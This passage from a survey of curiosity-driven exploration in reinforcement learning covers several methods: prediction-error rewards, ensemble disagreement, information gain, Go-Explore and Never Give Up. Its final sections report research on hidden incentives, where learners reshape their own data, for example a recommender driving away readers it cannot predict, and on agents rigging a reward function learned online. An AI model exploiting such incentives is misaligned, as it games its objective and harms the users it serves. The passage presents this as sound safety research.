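*Curiosity-Critic* starts from the broader goal of reducing the model's total error on everything the agent has visited. Calculating this directly would require retesting the model on the agent's whole history at every step. But if the agent doesn't discount future rewards, most of the terms cancel, and each visit contributes the error at that visit minus the error that will be left on the same transition when training ends.

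The agent can't know that final error, so a second network, the critic c, estimates it:

i = e(now) − c(s, a)

The critic trains on the model's error just after each update. Early in training, this error is a poor guide to the final error, but for a noisy transition it soon settles near the level that training cannot reduce. In the coin example with squared error, a perfect critic would output 0.25, and the agent would earn an average reward of 0.16 when it forecasts 0.9, 0.04 when it forecasts 0.7, and zero when it forecasts 0.5. The reward therefore measures how much the agent still has to learn rather than its most recent progress.

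The researchers point out that the critic's underestimates correct themselves. If its estimate for a noisy place is too low, the reward stays high, so the agent returns and the critic gets more data. An overestimate could last longer, because it makes a learnable place look like noise and gives the agent little reason to go back and collect the data that would correct it. In the experiment, the critic's estimates for learnable squares rose at first, because the world model's errors there were still large, then fell as the model improved. The agent also took 30% of its actions at random, so it never depended entirely on the critic.

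The experiment was the one on the half-random 30-by-30 grid, where RND on the screen had failed. These were the results for rewards based on improvement:

| Reward | Time in learnable half, last 5,000 steps | Final error there |
|---|---|---|
| Critic network | 70.9% | 1.86 |
| Critic stored as a table | 32.0% | 1.91 |
| One-step progress | 32.2% | 2.94 |
| Known noise level instead of a critic | 95.3% | 1.74 |

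The critic network did better than RND on the agent's position (2.22) and a random walk (2.35). It also brought the error below 3 sooner, after 13,400 steps, compared with 21,700 for RND on position and 34,400 for one-step progress. The network's advantage over the table was mostly speed, because what it learned about one square also improved its estimates for others in the same row or column.

One-step progress avoided the complete failure of raw prediction error, but the agent still spent two-thirds of the last 5,000 steps in the noisy half. Its world model ended up worse on average than the random walk's, but with only five runs, that difference isn't decisive. The agent's preference for the noisy half is more direct evidence that a noisy difference of two errors can mislead exploration in practice.

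These results come from a small grid where the world model receives the agent's exact position. The critic hasn't yet been tested on images or complex games, and the comparison leaves out ensembles because they need several world models.

### Disagreement among several models

An agent can also train several forward models and reward itself for reaching places where their predictions differ. Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta used five models, each with its own random starting weights and its own random sample of the agent's experience. Given the features of the current observation and an action, the reward is the variance of the K predictions around their average f̄:

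i = (1/K) Σₖ ‖fₖ(s, a) − f̄(s, a)‖²

If five models give a new coin a 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 chance of heads, the variance of their predictions is 0.08. After enough flips they all predict about 0.5, and the variance is close to zero even though each model still has a squared error of 0.25.

The next observation doesn't appear in the formula, so the agent can calculate the reward before it acts. Pathak and colleagues treated the reward as an ordinary function of the action and trained a policy on it directly by gradient descent. A real robot arm learned to interact with objects this way. The method worked only over short horizons, because predictions many steps ahead were too hard to learn.

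In Atari games with little randomness, rewarding disagreement between the models' predictions worked about as well as earlier curiosity rewards, or slightly better. A variant that instead rewarded differences in the models' errors did much worse. It gives no reward when two models have equally large errors, even if they predict completely different things.

Plan2Explore, the agent in *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models* (2020), uses its world model to imagine sequences of actions and trains its policy to reach places where it expects its models to disagree. This lets it seek out situations it hasn't yet encountered. On 20 control tasks, it learned from images and explored without task rewards. The paper reports the best results at the time for solving a task afterwards with little or no practice.

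The main drawback is the need for extra models. In *Variational Dynamic for Self-Supervised Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), the ensemble had 26.5 million parameters, ten times as many as ICM's forward model. Plan2Explore reduces this overhead by using small one-step models alongside a single large world model.

### Measuring changes in belief

A Bayesian agent assigns probabilities to many possible models of its world and updates them with each observation. The information gain is the KL divergence between the new beliefs and the old ones:

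i = KL(beliefs after ‖ beliefs before)

The agent gets no reward for a surprising observation that leaves its beliefs unchanged. Exact belief updates take far too much computation for a neural network, so *VIME* (Houthooft, Chen and colleagues, 2016) approximates them with a Bayesian neural network that stores a mean and a standard deviation for every weight. If an observation moves one weight's mean from 0 to 0.5 and its standard deviation from 1 to 0.8, that weight adds 0.17 to the reward.

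For each transition, VIME estimates how a single training step would change all these numbers and calculates the KL divergence from the result. It divides this divergence by a running median of earlier values so that the reward doesn't become too small to use as the agent learns. VIME actually trains the model later, on random samples of past transitions.

Houthooft and colleagues tested VIME on simulated control tasks with rare rewards, such as MountainCar and swinging a pole upright. Agents that explored by adding random noise to their actions almost never reached the goal, and VIME did much better. VIME's performance depends on how well its network represents uncertainty, which it approximates by treating every weight as independent of the others. *Noisy Natural Gradient as Variational Inference* (2017) used a more accurate approximation with the same policy-training algorithm and reported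 considerably more efficient exploration on all three tasks tested.

Houthooft and colleagues also found a close link between their reward and learning progress. Schmidhuber had suggested rewarding an agent for finding a shorter description of its past experience. If the belief updates are exact, Schmidhuber's reward is the same KL divergence with the two sets of beliefs swapped. Houthooft and colleagues noticed no significant difference between the two rewards in their experiments.

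### Why information gain should fade

VIME can calculate its reward only after the agent has seen the outcome. To plan ahead, an agent needs the expected information gain of an action, which Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025), in *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write as a difference of entropies. Entropy is the average surprisal of an outcome, and H stands for it here:

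expected gain = H(average forecast) − average of H(each forecast)

If one model gives a coin a 0.9 chance of heads and another gives it a 0.1 chance, their average forecast is 0.5, which has an entropy of 1 bit. Each model's own forecast has an entropy of 0.47 bits, so the expected information gain from a flip is 0.53 bits. If both models forecast 0.5, the gain is zero. Expected information gain measures how much the models disagree, so an ensemble gives a practical estimate of it.

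Caron and colleagues prove that information gain falls to zero as the agent collects more data, provided that its initial beliefs don't rule out the truth and some technical conditions hold. An intrinsic reward based on information gain then stops distorting the task.

The decline can be very slow. For one standard kind of Bayesian model, they derive a rate of

n^(−1/(2 + d/α))

where n is the number of observations, d is the number of inputs and α measures how smooth the world's dynamics are. With d = 3 and α = 1, halving the gain takes 32 times as much data. With d = 10, it takes about 4,000 times as much. The calculation assumes that the agent collects data passively, and an agent that chooses its data well may learn faster.

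Their experiments used a version of MountainCar in which the noise was stronger at high speeds and near the bottom of the valley. Agents that planned with expected information gain reached the goal within 1,000 steps in 18 of 20 runs, compared with 8 for agents that planned with the entropy of their predictions, which includes the noise. Planning was as important as the reward. In the version with constant noise, planning agents rewarded for expected information gain succeeded in 17 of 20 runs, while agents that added the same reward to past experience without planning got the worst possible score.

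The researchers also compared ensembles with Gaussian processes, which represent uncertainty more exactly but have a basic training time that grows with the cube of the number of observations. On a simple chain of 50 states, the Gaussian processes did only slightly better.

### Rewarding each gap only once

An agent that adds up its models' disagreement over a planned route can count the same gap in its knowledge many times. If the models disagree about one junction in a maze, a plan that stays there for 15 steps collects the reward 15 times, although the first visit may resolve the disagreement. *CIG* (Joseph, Fechner and colleagues, 2026) introduced a reward called Conditional Information Gain to correct this.

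For each planned step, their method records how each model's prediction differs from the average. It then measures the overlap K between the disagreements at different steps. For the second step of a plan, the reward is

i₂ = log(K₂₂ + ρ − K₁₂² / (K₁₁ + ρ))

Here K₁₁ and K₂₂ are the disagreements at the two steps, K₁₂ is their overlap, and ρ depends on the estimated noise. Suppose both disagreements are 1 and ρ is 0.1. If the disagreements are unrelated, K₁₂ is 0 and the second step's reward is log 1.1, or about 0.10, the same as the first step's. If they are identical, K₁₂ is 1 and the second step's reward is log 0.19, or about −1.66. Plan2Explore would give each step a reward of 1 in both cases. For longer plans, the method subtracts the overlap with all the earlier steps together. With plans of 15 steps, this takes little computation compared with running the models.

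Joseph and colleagues tested seven rewards on the same world-model system, DreamerV2, with five runs per task and no task reward. The twelve tasks included grid mazes with doors and keys, a four-legged robot in a maze, and a robot arm moving objects. Five had a distraction the agent could trigger, such as a floor that changed to random colours.

- In a maze of seven rooms, the new reward led to about ten times as many successes as Plan2Explore.
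- In the grid mazes with distractions, RND, ICM and three novelty-based rewards almost never succeeded. Plan2Explore still had some successes, and the new reward had more in every maze.
- In a maze with hidden keys and blocked doors, but no distraction, a novelty reward called APT had about twice as many successes as the new one.
- In an easy scene with a drawer, a window and buttons, Plan2Explore and RND tried everything sooner.

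Averaged over the middle half of the results from the twelve tasks, the new reward scored highest, and its confidence interval didn't overlap with any other method's. Plan2Explore used the same ensemble, so the difference in their scores came from how each method calculated its reward.

The study also showed a limit of small ensembles. An agent that treats five models as the only possibilities can learn at most which one is right, or about 2.3 bits, and one observation may be enough to identify it. Joseph and colleagues avoid this limit by adding up the models' disagreement over all the features. When they removed this step, the four-legged robot's exploration stalled early in training.

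### Models that agree and are wrong

Disagreement reveals a gap in the agent's knowledge only if the models make different predictions there. Suppose every door an agent has tried was unlocked, but the next one is locked. All five models may predict that it will open, in which case the agent gets no disagreement reward for trying it and may never find out that it is locked. Training the models on different samples doesn't help if none of the samples contains a locked door.

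Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026) observed a related collapse in *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators*. They had planned to measure uncertainty with five networks that estimated future returns, but the variance across the networks fell to about one ten-millionth, so they based the reward on a visit count instead. The networks weren't forward models, and they learned from shared targets, which makes agreement more likely.

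Furutanpey and Dustdar also tested Pathak and colleagues' reward in a game of catching butterflies that move at random. The agent caught 1.72 per episode, compared with 2.29 for an agent acting randomly. An agent that correctly ignores random movement has little reason to chase butterflies, so the low score doesn't show that the models were wrong. In a maze with nothing random in it, the agent's best result with the same reward was reaching the exit every time.

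These experiments did not show forward models making the same mistakes, so that concern remains theoretical. Joseph and colleagues trained five models on the same data, varying only their starting weights, and the models' disagreement still guided exploration well. But a coverage score can't reveal a gap that all the models share unless another method finds what they missed.

### Forgetting and relearning

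Neural networks often forget old material when they train on something new. Suppose a model's error in room A falls from 1 to 0.1, earning the agent a reward of 0.9. While the agent explores room B, the error in A climbs back to 0.6. When the agent returns, it can earn another 0.5 for relearning A. If the model forgets B while relearning A, the agent could keep alternating between the rooms and collecting reward without the model ever predicting both well at the same time.

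The usual formulas allow this because they don't penalise the agent for what it forgets elsewhere. *Curiosity-Critic* criticises Schmidhuber's two rewards on similar grounds, arguing that a reward based only on the current transition may let earlier learning degrade. Its own practical formula has the same problem, since it also depends on the current error, which rises again when the model forgets. Ensembles could have this problem too if their members forget in different ways.

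None of the experiments described here tested for this. Detecting it would require tracking the model's error in places the agent has left and checking whether the agent is rewarded again for relearning what the model once knew. In Hou and colleagues' run on Montezuma's Revenge, the reward faded and then rose sharply at around 20 million steps, but the agent had just entered a region it had never seen, so new learning is the more likely explanation. Storing past transitions and training on them repeatedly, as LPM and VIME do, should also reduce forgetting, at least while the old data remain in memory.

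## Fading rewards, detachment and derailment

An exploration bonus has to run out as places become familiar, because otherwise the agent would keep revisiting them to earn it instead of doing its task. But since the policy learns from this bonus, its objective keeps changing while there is still something to explore, and afterwards the bonus gives it no guidance.

Ady, Shariff and colleagues (2022), in *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have*, use the example of a reader who finishes a novel and immediately returns to the bookshop for another. The reader loses interest in the finished book but still values the shop because it supplies new ones. An agent with an ordinary exploration bonus judges a place by the bonuses it has collected there, so it may keep valuing a place that has nothing new left.

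### A moving target

Suppose an agent learned that going through a certain door was worth 10, because the room behind it was new. The room is now familiar and worth only 1, while another door is worth 2. Each time the agent uses the first door, its estimate moves a tenth of the way towards the true value. After ten visits the estimate is still 4.1, and it takes 21 visits to fall below 2.

Morere and Ramos (2020), in *Intrinsic Exploration as Multi-Objective RL*, argue that agents explore too much for this reason and can get stuck moving back and forth between neighbouring states. Learning from rewards that keep changing also takes more data, which is especially wasteful when the task's own rewards never change.

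The best policy changes too. Creus Castanyer, Romoff and Berseth (2023), in *Improving Intrinsic Exploration by Creating Stationary Objectives*, compare this to a reward that differs between odd and even time steps. If the policy can't tell which kind of step it is on, it can't always choose the best action. A count bonus depends on visit counts, which the policy normally can't see either. The usual proofs that an agent's value estimates converge assume a fixed reward, so they don't cover this case.

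A bonus can also vanish before the policy has learned from it. Burda and colleagues describe bonuses as stepping stones to nearby new states, so a policy that learns too slowly may miss the next one. Badia and colleagues say that designers have to carefully match the speed of learning to the speed at which the bonus vanishes. Once it has vanished, the agent goes back to exploring by random actions. With random network distillation (RND), the bonus can vanish early because the predictor may generalise too well.

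### Dividing by a running standard deviation

The size of a prediction error varies greatly between games and over the course of training, so a weight β that suits one stage may be far too small later. Burda and colleagues therefore divide each intrinsic reward by σ, a running estimate of the standard deviation of the intrinsic returns:

i′ = i / σ

This keeps the scale steady, but it can also hide the fading. If every bonus falls to a tenth of its earlier size, so do the returns and their standard deviation, and i′ stays the same. The policy then gets as much reward when almost nothing new is left to find as it did at the start.

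Dividing the bonus by σ, the running estimate of the returns' standard deviation, hides more of the bonus's decline when σ covers only recent returns. Suppose a typical bonus and the standard deviation of the returns both fall from 10 to 1 halfway through training. The scaled bonus starts at 10/10 = 1. If σ reflects only recent returns, the scaled bonus is still 1/1 = 1 at the end. If σ covers all of training and the average return hasn't changed, σ is about 7.1 and the scaled bonus is about 0.14.

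When scaling hides the fading, the curiosity bonus has as much weight relative to the game score as before, even though little is left to find. If the remaining errors come from noise, the division also magnifies the noise. The scaled bonus still ranks places correctly at any one moment, which may be enough for exploration. But a designer who wants to know how much the agent still has to learn must record the raw bonus too.

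### Detachment

*Go-Explore* (2019) proposed detachment and derailment as two reasons why agents with intrinsic rewards get stuck. Detachment means that an agent loses track of a promising area after using up the reward that led there. The paper illustrates this with an agent that starts each episode between two mazes.

Suppose each maze is a line of ten rooms, and the agent gets a count bonus of 1/√n for each room it enters.

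1. By chance the agent goes left first. It learns its way through five rooms and visits each 100 times, so each now pays 0.1. The sixth room, which it has never entered, would pay 1.
2. A few random actions take it into the maze on the right, where the first room pays 1. The policy shifts to the right, and the agent explores all ten rooms until they too pay 0.1.
3. Meanwhile, training on the right-hand maze has overwritten what the network knew about the left one. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting.
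4. Back at the start, the first room on either side pays 0.1. The sixth room on the left would still pay 1, but the agent no longer knows how to get there, and the rooms on the way offer almost no reward.

The agent is now worse off than when it first went left. Suppose crossing a room takes ten correct choices between two actions, and any mistake sends the agent back to the start. An agent acting at random needs about 2¹⁰, or a thousand, attempts to cross one room. The first time, the agent earned a new bonus for each crossing, so it could learn one room before trying the next, and five rooms took about 5,000 attempts. Without those bonuses, it has to make all 50 choices correctly by luck, which takes about 2⁵⁰, or a quadrillion, attempts.

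Fading alone would not cause this, because an agent that still had accurate value estimates for the left-hand maze would expect a reward beyond the fifth room. Storing old experience and training on it again could preserve those estimates, but *Go-Explore* argues that the store would have to be very large, which makes training less stable. Another idea is to let the bonuses slowly grow back, but the agent might then repeat the same cycle indefinitely.

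### Derailment

Derailment means failing to get back to a promising state because random exploratory actions interrupt the way there. Suppose the path is 100 steps long, any random action on it is fatal, and the agent acts randomly 5% of the time. Its chance of arriving is

0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.006

or about 0.6%, even if it knows the way perfectly and a large bonus is waiting at the end. Reducing the randomness helps it arrive but leaves it exploring less once it gets there:

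| Random actions | Chance of completing the path | Random actions in the next 100 steps, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.003% | 10 |
| 5% | 0.6% | 5 |
| 1% | 37% | 1 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 0.1 |

Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2021) point out in *First return, then explore* that starting with a lot of randomness and gradually reducing it doesn't solve the problem. The agent can't reach the distant state until the randomness is low, and by then it hardly explores. Ideally the policy would act decisively in familiar places and randomly in new ones, but neural networks are often overconfident about inputs unlike their training data.

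The same researchers found evidence of derailment in a simulated task where a robot arm had to put an object on a shelf. They trained an agent with a count bonus for a billion frames, and it never earned the task reward. In all 20 runs, the agent discovered how to touch the object and how to grip it with both sides of the gripper. But in 18 of those runs, the agent gripped the object less than a tenth as often as it touched it, even though gripping was among the rarest states it had found and so carried one of the highest bonuses.

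So the agent couldn't reliably get back to a state its reward favoured. Derailment could explain this, but gripping is also hard to learn in its own right, and the counts are consistent with both explanations.

### How Go-Explore works

The Go-Explore algorithm stores promising states and returns to them before it starts exploring. In the main version:

1. It keeps an archive of "cells", which are groups of similar states. In 2019 the researchers made the cells by shrinking each screen to an 11-by-8 greyscale image, so that screens with the same small image shared a cell. For each cell, the archive stores a saved game state, the actions that led there and the score.
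2. It picks a cell, favouring ones it has rarely visited or that recently led to new cells. Every cell keeps some chance of selection.
3. It returns to the cell by loading the saved game, with no random actions on the way.
4. It explores from there with up to 100 random actions, each of which has a 95% chance of repeating the one before.
5. It adds any new cells to the archive. If it has reached a known cell with a higher score, or with the same score in fewer steps, it replaces the old route.
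6. After many rounds, it trains a policy to match or beat the best routes in a version of the game with randomness. The researchers call this step robustification, and it uses Salimans and Chen's method of working backwards along a route.

The archive prevents detachment, and returning without random actions prevents derailment. Steps 1 to 5 don't use a neural network. The algorithm uses novelty to decide where to search but doesn't train a policy to maximise a novelty reward.

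In the 2019 experiments on Montezuma's Revenge, 57 of 100 searches solved the first level within 1.2 billion frames. Robustification worked 40% of the time when it used one route, and in all five attempts when it used ten. The resulting policies averaged 43,763 points, compared with 34,900 for a human expert. When the researchers used hand-written code to build cells from the character's position, room, level and keys, the average rose to 666,474.

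The search also found a little-known bug in the game. After a certain sequence of actions, the character can stay in the treasure room at the end of the level while gems worth 1,000 points each keep appearing. In 51 of the 57 successful searches, the highest-scoring route used this bug, so the researchers removed those routes before training policies.

Ecoffet and colleagues extended the work to 11 difficult Atari games, with an automatic way of choosing how far to shrink the screen. The policies beat the average human in all 11. The table shows some of the scores, and its third column includes only earlier methods that other researchers had tested with sticky actions:

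| Game | Go-Explore | Best earlier method | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 43,791 | 11,618 | 4,753 |
| Pitfall! | 6,954 | 0 | 6,463 |
| Private Eye | 95,756 | 26,364 | 69,571 |
| Skiing | −3,660 | −10,386 | −4,336 |
| Solaris | 19,671 | 3,282 | 12,326 |

With hand-coded cells, the policies averaged 1,731,645 points in Montezuma's Revenge, above the human world record of 1.2 million. In the robot task, Go-Explore found ways to reach all four shelves using a fiftieth of the frames given to the count-bonus agent, and 99% of the attempts to train a reliable policy from those solutions succeeded.

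### Saved states and lucky routes

The main objection to Go-Explore is that it loads saved states, which the other agents can't do. *Go-Explore* acknowledges the debate and distinguishes tasks with randomness only at test time from tasks with randomness during training too. Many robots learn in simulators, which researchers can reset and make deterministic, so the paper argues that they should use these advantages where they exist. The paper's scores apply only to tasks that allow deterministic training.

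Saved states can also produce routes that no policy could reliably follow. Ecoffet and colleagues give the example of a robot that has to cross a busy highway, with a safe overpass some distance away. Suppose the highway has five lanes and the robot has a 10% chance of crossing each one. A search that saves its progress after every lane needs about ten attempts per lane, or 50 in all, but a robot that has to cross all five in one go succeeds once in 100,000 attempts. The highway route still replaces the overpass in the archive because it is shorter. The researchers say this wasn't a major problem in their experiments.

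Another version doesn't load saved states. It trains a policy to follow a sequence of cells back to the chosen cell, and adds extra randomness only if the agent takes too long to reach the next one. Because the agent has to repeat every route under random conditions, it is unlikely to rely on one that works only by luck, such as a dash across the highway. After returning, it can also explore by giving the policy new cells to aim for. This eventually discovered more than four times as many cells as random actions did.

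This version averaged 97,728 points in Montezuma's Revenge and 20,093 in Pitfall!, so Go-Explore's success doesn't depend entirely on saved states. But the saved-state version averaged 1,731,645 and 102,571 with the same hand-coded cells, so saved states are still a large advantage. Mhammedi and Cohan's 2026 search also relies on them. The test doesn't show how well the policy-based version would do with cells made from shrunken screens.

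### Bonuses that reset each episode

Never Give Up, the agent built by Badia and colleagues, makes the path back worth following again. It multiplies a bonus that resets every episode by a lifelong measure of novelty:

i = (episodic bonus) × min(max(α, 1), 5)

The episodic bonus is roughly 1/√n, where n counts similar states in the current episode. The multiplier α, which comes from RND, is 1 when the RND error is average and rises by 1 for each standard deviation above that, so an observation whose error is two standard deviations above average triples the bonus. A very familiar observation has an α below 1, but the formula raises α to 1, so lifelong familiarity never reduces the episodic bonus.

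In the two-maze example, the bonus for the five known rooms on the left would reset at the start of every episode. *Go-Explore* warned that letting intrinsic rewards grow back, as they would here, might lead to an endless cycle. In Pitfall!, however, Never Give Up crossed 14 rooms before finding its first points and visited an average of 46 rooms per episode, so a resetting bonus can sustain exploration over a long distance.

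The bonus never disappears, so it could distract the agent from its task forever. Badia and colleagues therefore trained one network to represent 32 policies, each with a different weight on the bonus, from 0 to 0.3. They evaluated the agent using the policy with weight 0, which is trained only to score points. They also gave the network the previous bonus as an input and a memory of the episode so far, because the bonus depends on what the agent has already done.

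These are average scores over three runs of 35 billion frames. All the agents used the same base algorithm, R2D2:

| Game | RND bonus | Never Give Up, 1 policy | 1 policy, no lifelong term | 32 policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 10,400 | 8,700 | 3,000 | 10,400 |
| Pitfall! | −0.5 | 9,400 | 15,200 | 8,400 |
| Private Eye | 19,500 | 60,600 | 40,600 | 100,000 |
| Pong | 20.7 | −9.4 | −8.1 | 19.6 |

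In Pong, the agent with a single policy lost badly because it could never stop exploring, while the agent with 32 policies had one that played only to win. The lifelong term helped in Montezuma's Revenge but not in Pitfall!. The researchers suggest this is because many rooms in Pitfall! look alike, the on-screen timer makes old places seem new, and RND draws the agent to dangerous objects.

Resetting the bonus also depends on good features. In a maze whose walls changed colour at random on every step, an agent with inverse-dynamics features followed each branch to its end before turning back. An agent with random features earned its bonus by moving back and forth between two squares, because the changing colours made the squares look new each time.

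### Separating exploration from the task

Morere and Ramos keep separate value estimates, as the RND agent does, with Q for the task's rewards and U for exploration bonuses. But they combine the two only when the agent chooses an action:

D = Q + κU

If an agent learns a single value from the sum of the task reward and the exploration bonus, changing the weight on exploration affects only future rewards, and the old bonuses stay in the value estimate. If it learns a separate value for each, setting the exploration weight κ to 0 turns exploration off immediately. Morere and Ramos report that their method explored better than agents with added bonuses on a set of simulated control tasks.

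In *Agent57*, Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020) made a similar change to Never Give Up, which could be unstable when its two rewards differed greatly in size, frequency or noise. They used a separate network for each reward. In theory, this optimises the same objective as a single network, but each network can adapt to the scale of its own reward.

The agent also chooses which of its 32 policies to follow in each episode, based on game scores from the last 160 episodes. Older scores are a poor guide because the policies keep changing. The best choice may shift during training from a policy that explores a lot to one that pursues points.

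Agent57 was the first deep reinforcement learning agent to beat the standard human score on all 57 games in a widely used Atari benchmark. Ecoffet and colleagues object that its tests were mostly deterministic and therefore easier than the accepted standard. Agent57 also needed a great deal of experience. According to *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022), it scored about 3,100 points in the game Alien after 1 billion frames and 253,000 after 90 billion. A later agent, MEME, scored 41,000 after 200 million frames.

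Using separate policies for the task and for exploration protects the task policy from the changing bonus, but the exploration policy still has to learn from that bonus, as Creus Castanyer and colleagues point out.

### Giving the policy the visit counts

SOFE (Stationary Objectives for Exploration) gives the policy the numbers that determine the bonus. For example, if an agent has visited room A 100 times and room B once, a policy that receives only the rooms as input has to change its behaviour as the counts even out. If it also receives the counts, it can follow the same rule throughout and go to the room it has visited less.

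The bonus still shrinks as the counts rise, but the same combination of state and counts always gives the same reward, so the reward is stationary. The disadvantage is that the policy must learn from a much larger input.

SOFE gives the agent a map of all the counts when the bonus is count-based, and the mean and spread of a bell-shaped distribution when the method rewards states that are unlikely under that distribution. Creus Castanyer and colleagues also applied SOFE to E3B, a bonus for images that compares the features of each new observation with a matrix summarising the episode so far. The matrix is 512 by 512, or 262,144 numbers.

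They tested SOFE in several settings, with six runs in most of them:

- **Exploration without a task.** In three mazes and a large 3D map with lava, water and jump pads, agents given the counts generally covered more ground than agents with the same bonus but no counts.
- **A distant goal.** In a maze where the goal was 75 coordinated actions away, agents without a bonus never found it. Agents trained with PPO and A2C, another standard algorithm, came close to the best possible result only with SOFE. PPO with a memory network could in principle have learned to count for itself, but it also needed SOFE to do this well.
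- **Image-based mazes.** In a maze game whose layout and appearance changed every episode, E3B reached the goal consistently only with SOFE.

In another test, trained agents received false counts that marked every square but one as visited. The agents headed for that square, which shows that they used the counts to choose a destination. This could help with detachment, because the counts would still show that the sixth room was unexplored after the agent had finished the other maze. But the agent would still have to get there, so SOFE doesn't prevent it from forgetting the way or being derailed.

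The comparison with separate policies gave mixed results. In DeepSea, the agent moves down a square grid one row at a time and must keep choosing right to reach a goal worth 1, although each step to the right costs a little. The researchers compared SOFE with DeRL, which trains one policy to explore and another to do the task. These are the average returns with two base algorithms, DQN and A2C:

| Grid size | DeRL, DQN | SOFE, DQN | DeRL, A2C | SOFE, A2C |
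|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| 14 | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.45 |
| 20 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.11 |
| 24 | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| 30 | 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.09 | 0.04 |

SOFE clearly led on average only with DQN on some of the larger grids, and its results there still varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.33 at size 30. With A2C, it mostly did worse. The researchers nonetheless conclude that SOFE is simpler and does better on the harder grids.

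SOFE works best when a short list of numbers fully determines the bonus. With ICM or RND, the bonus depends on all the weights of a network that is still learning, and giving a policy millions of weights as input would be impractical. E3B's matrix doesn't fully determine its bonus either, because the bonus also depends on a feature network whose weights change during training. SOFE therefore makes E3B's reward more stationary but not fully stationary, and the improvement in the image-based mazes suggests that this can be enough to help.

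## Incentives to shape the data a reward is learned from

A policy that receives its visit counts as input, as in SOFE, can learn that entering a room lowers the bonus for entering it again. It could then choose where to go partly for the effect on its later bonuses. Every learned intrinsic reward involves a similar loop, because the policy collects the data used to train the model that computes its later rewards.

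A learner gains by steering this loop if its choices affect later rewards and its training gives it credit for those rewards. Curious agents generally meet the first condition. Whether they meet the second depends on the training method, and a designer can change that by accident.

### Hidden incentives

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, give the example of a news recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks. It can raise its score by predicting better or by changing its audience, for instance by driving away the readers whose clicks it can't predict. An auto-induced distributional shift is a change in a learner's data caused by its own outputs. Such shifts can be desirable, as when a collision alarm prevents the crashes it predicts.

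An incentive is present if a behaviour would improve the learner's performance. It is hidden if the learner behaves as if the incentive were absent, no matter how long it trains. Suppose a recommender's training only compares its current prediction with the current click. Driving readers away would still raise its future scores, but the training never links a recommendation to its effect on the later audience.

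Krueger and colleagues built two small tests to find out which learning methods keep such an incentive hidden. In the first, a learner predicts two random numbers at every step, both with a mean of zero. If it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other will be exactly zero at the next step. If both numbers have a variance of 1, predicting zero for both gives an expected total squared error of 2 per step. Predicting slightly more than 0.5 for one adds about 0.25 to its error but removes the other's error of 1, so the total is about 1.25.

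The second test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous action:

| | Cooperates now | Defects now |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated last time | 0 | 0.5 |
| Defected last time | −1 | −0.5 |

Defecting raises the agent's current reward by 0.5 but lowers its next reward by 1, so an agent with a discount factor above 0.5 should cooperate. An agent that always cooperates earns 0 per step, and one that always defects earns −0.5. The researchers set the discount factor to 0, which should make the agent maximize only its current reward and defect. If it cooperates anyway, it fails the test because it has found an incentive that its designer meant to hide.

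### How an outer loop reveals the incentive

Ordinary learners almost always passed both tests. They often failed when the researchers added population-based training, even though each learner still had a discount factor of 0. This outer loop trains many learners in parallel, regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, and varies their learning rates.

Selection can favour cooperation even if it is based on only one step's reward. Suppose five learners all cooperate and earn 0. One starts to defect and earns 0.5, so the outer loop copies it over one of the others. Two steps later, the results of their own earlier defections reduce both defectors' reward to −0.5. This is less than the cooperators earn, so the outer loop starts to replace the defectors.

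Failures were more common with large populations and frequent selection. A large population is more likely to contain an unusually cooperative learner for the outer loop to copy.

The researchers also found a failure with no outer loop. Q-learning with a discount factor of 0 keeps an average of the rewards that followed each action. In 10 of 30 runs, the agent learned to cooperate most of the time. It usually repeats its last action, so each average mixes the effect of the action with the effect of having taken the same action just before. This happened only from a specially chosen starting point, but it lasted in runs of 50,000 steps. A discount factor of 0 therefore doesn't guarantee that a learner will ignore the future.

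Their remedy is context swapping. They run several learners, each in its own copy of the environment, and move each learner to a different copy at every step. If a learner cooperates, the next learner in that copy gets the benefit. In the two tests, this reduced failures to nearly the level of ordinary learners, although cooperation still reached 20% with ten learners and selection at every step.

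### A simulated news recommender

Krueger and colleagues then simulated a news service with ten types of reader and ten types of article. Recommending an article to one type of reader increased that type's interest in similar articles. It also changed how often those readers came back, depending on how much the article interested them. The recommender was a small neural network that learned to predict clicks.

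With population-based training, which selected for accuracy, the recommenders became accurate sooner. Readers' interests also drifted faster and further, and the mix of readers changed faster. After a few hundred steps, one type of reader typically made up almost the whole audience.

More accurate recommenders might change their audience more as a side effect of their accuracy, so the researchers also compared recommenders at the same accuracy. Those with the outer loop caused larger shifts than those without it when accuracy was above 60%, but smaller shifts when it was below, which suggests that only fairly good predictors could exploit the incentive. The simulation had these shifts built in, so it can't be used to estimate how large they are in real news services.

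Context swapping had no significant effect on the shifts here when the outer loop was present, and it made learning harder without the outer loop. The researchers think this is because the audiences in different copies become less alike, so the best recommendation in one copy may be a poor one in another. Curious agents would probably have the same problem, since predictors trained on different experience would give high rewards in different places.

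### Rigging a learned reward function

Some agents have to learn what their goal is while they are already pursuing it. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, use the example of a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and accepts the answer as final. Success is worth 10 if the goal is banking but only 1 if the goal is medicine. They distinguish three cases:

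- **Uninfluenceable.** Facts outside the agent's control settle the reward function, and the agent only discovers them. This is the case if the parents always agree, because either parent reveals the same fact.
- **Unriggable.** The agent can't change which reward function it will learn on average. Suppose each parent answers at random, independently of the other. Whichever parent the child asks, the chance of hearing "banker" is 50%.
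- **Riggable.** The agent can change that average. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", it can choose its own goal by choosing whom to ask.

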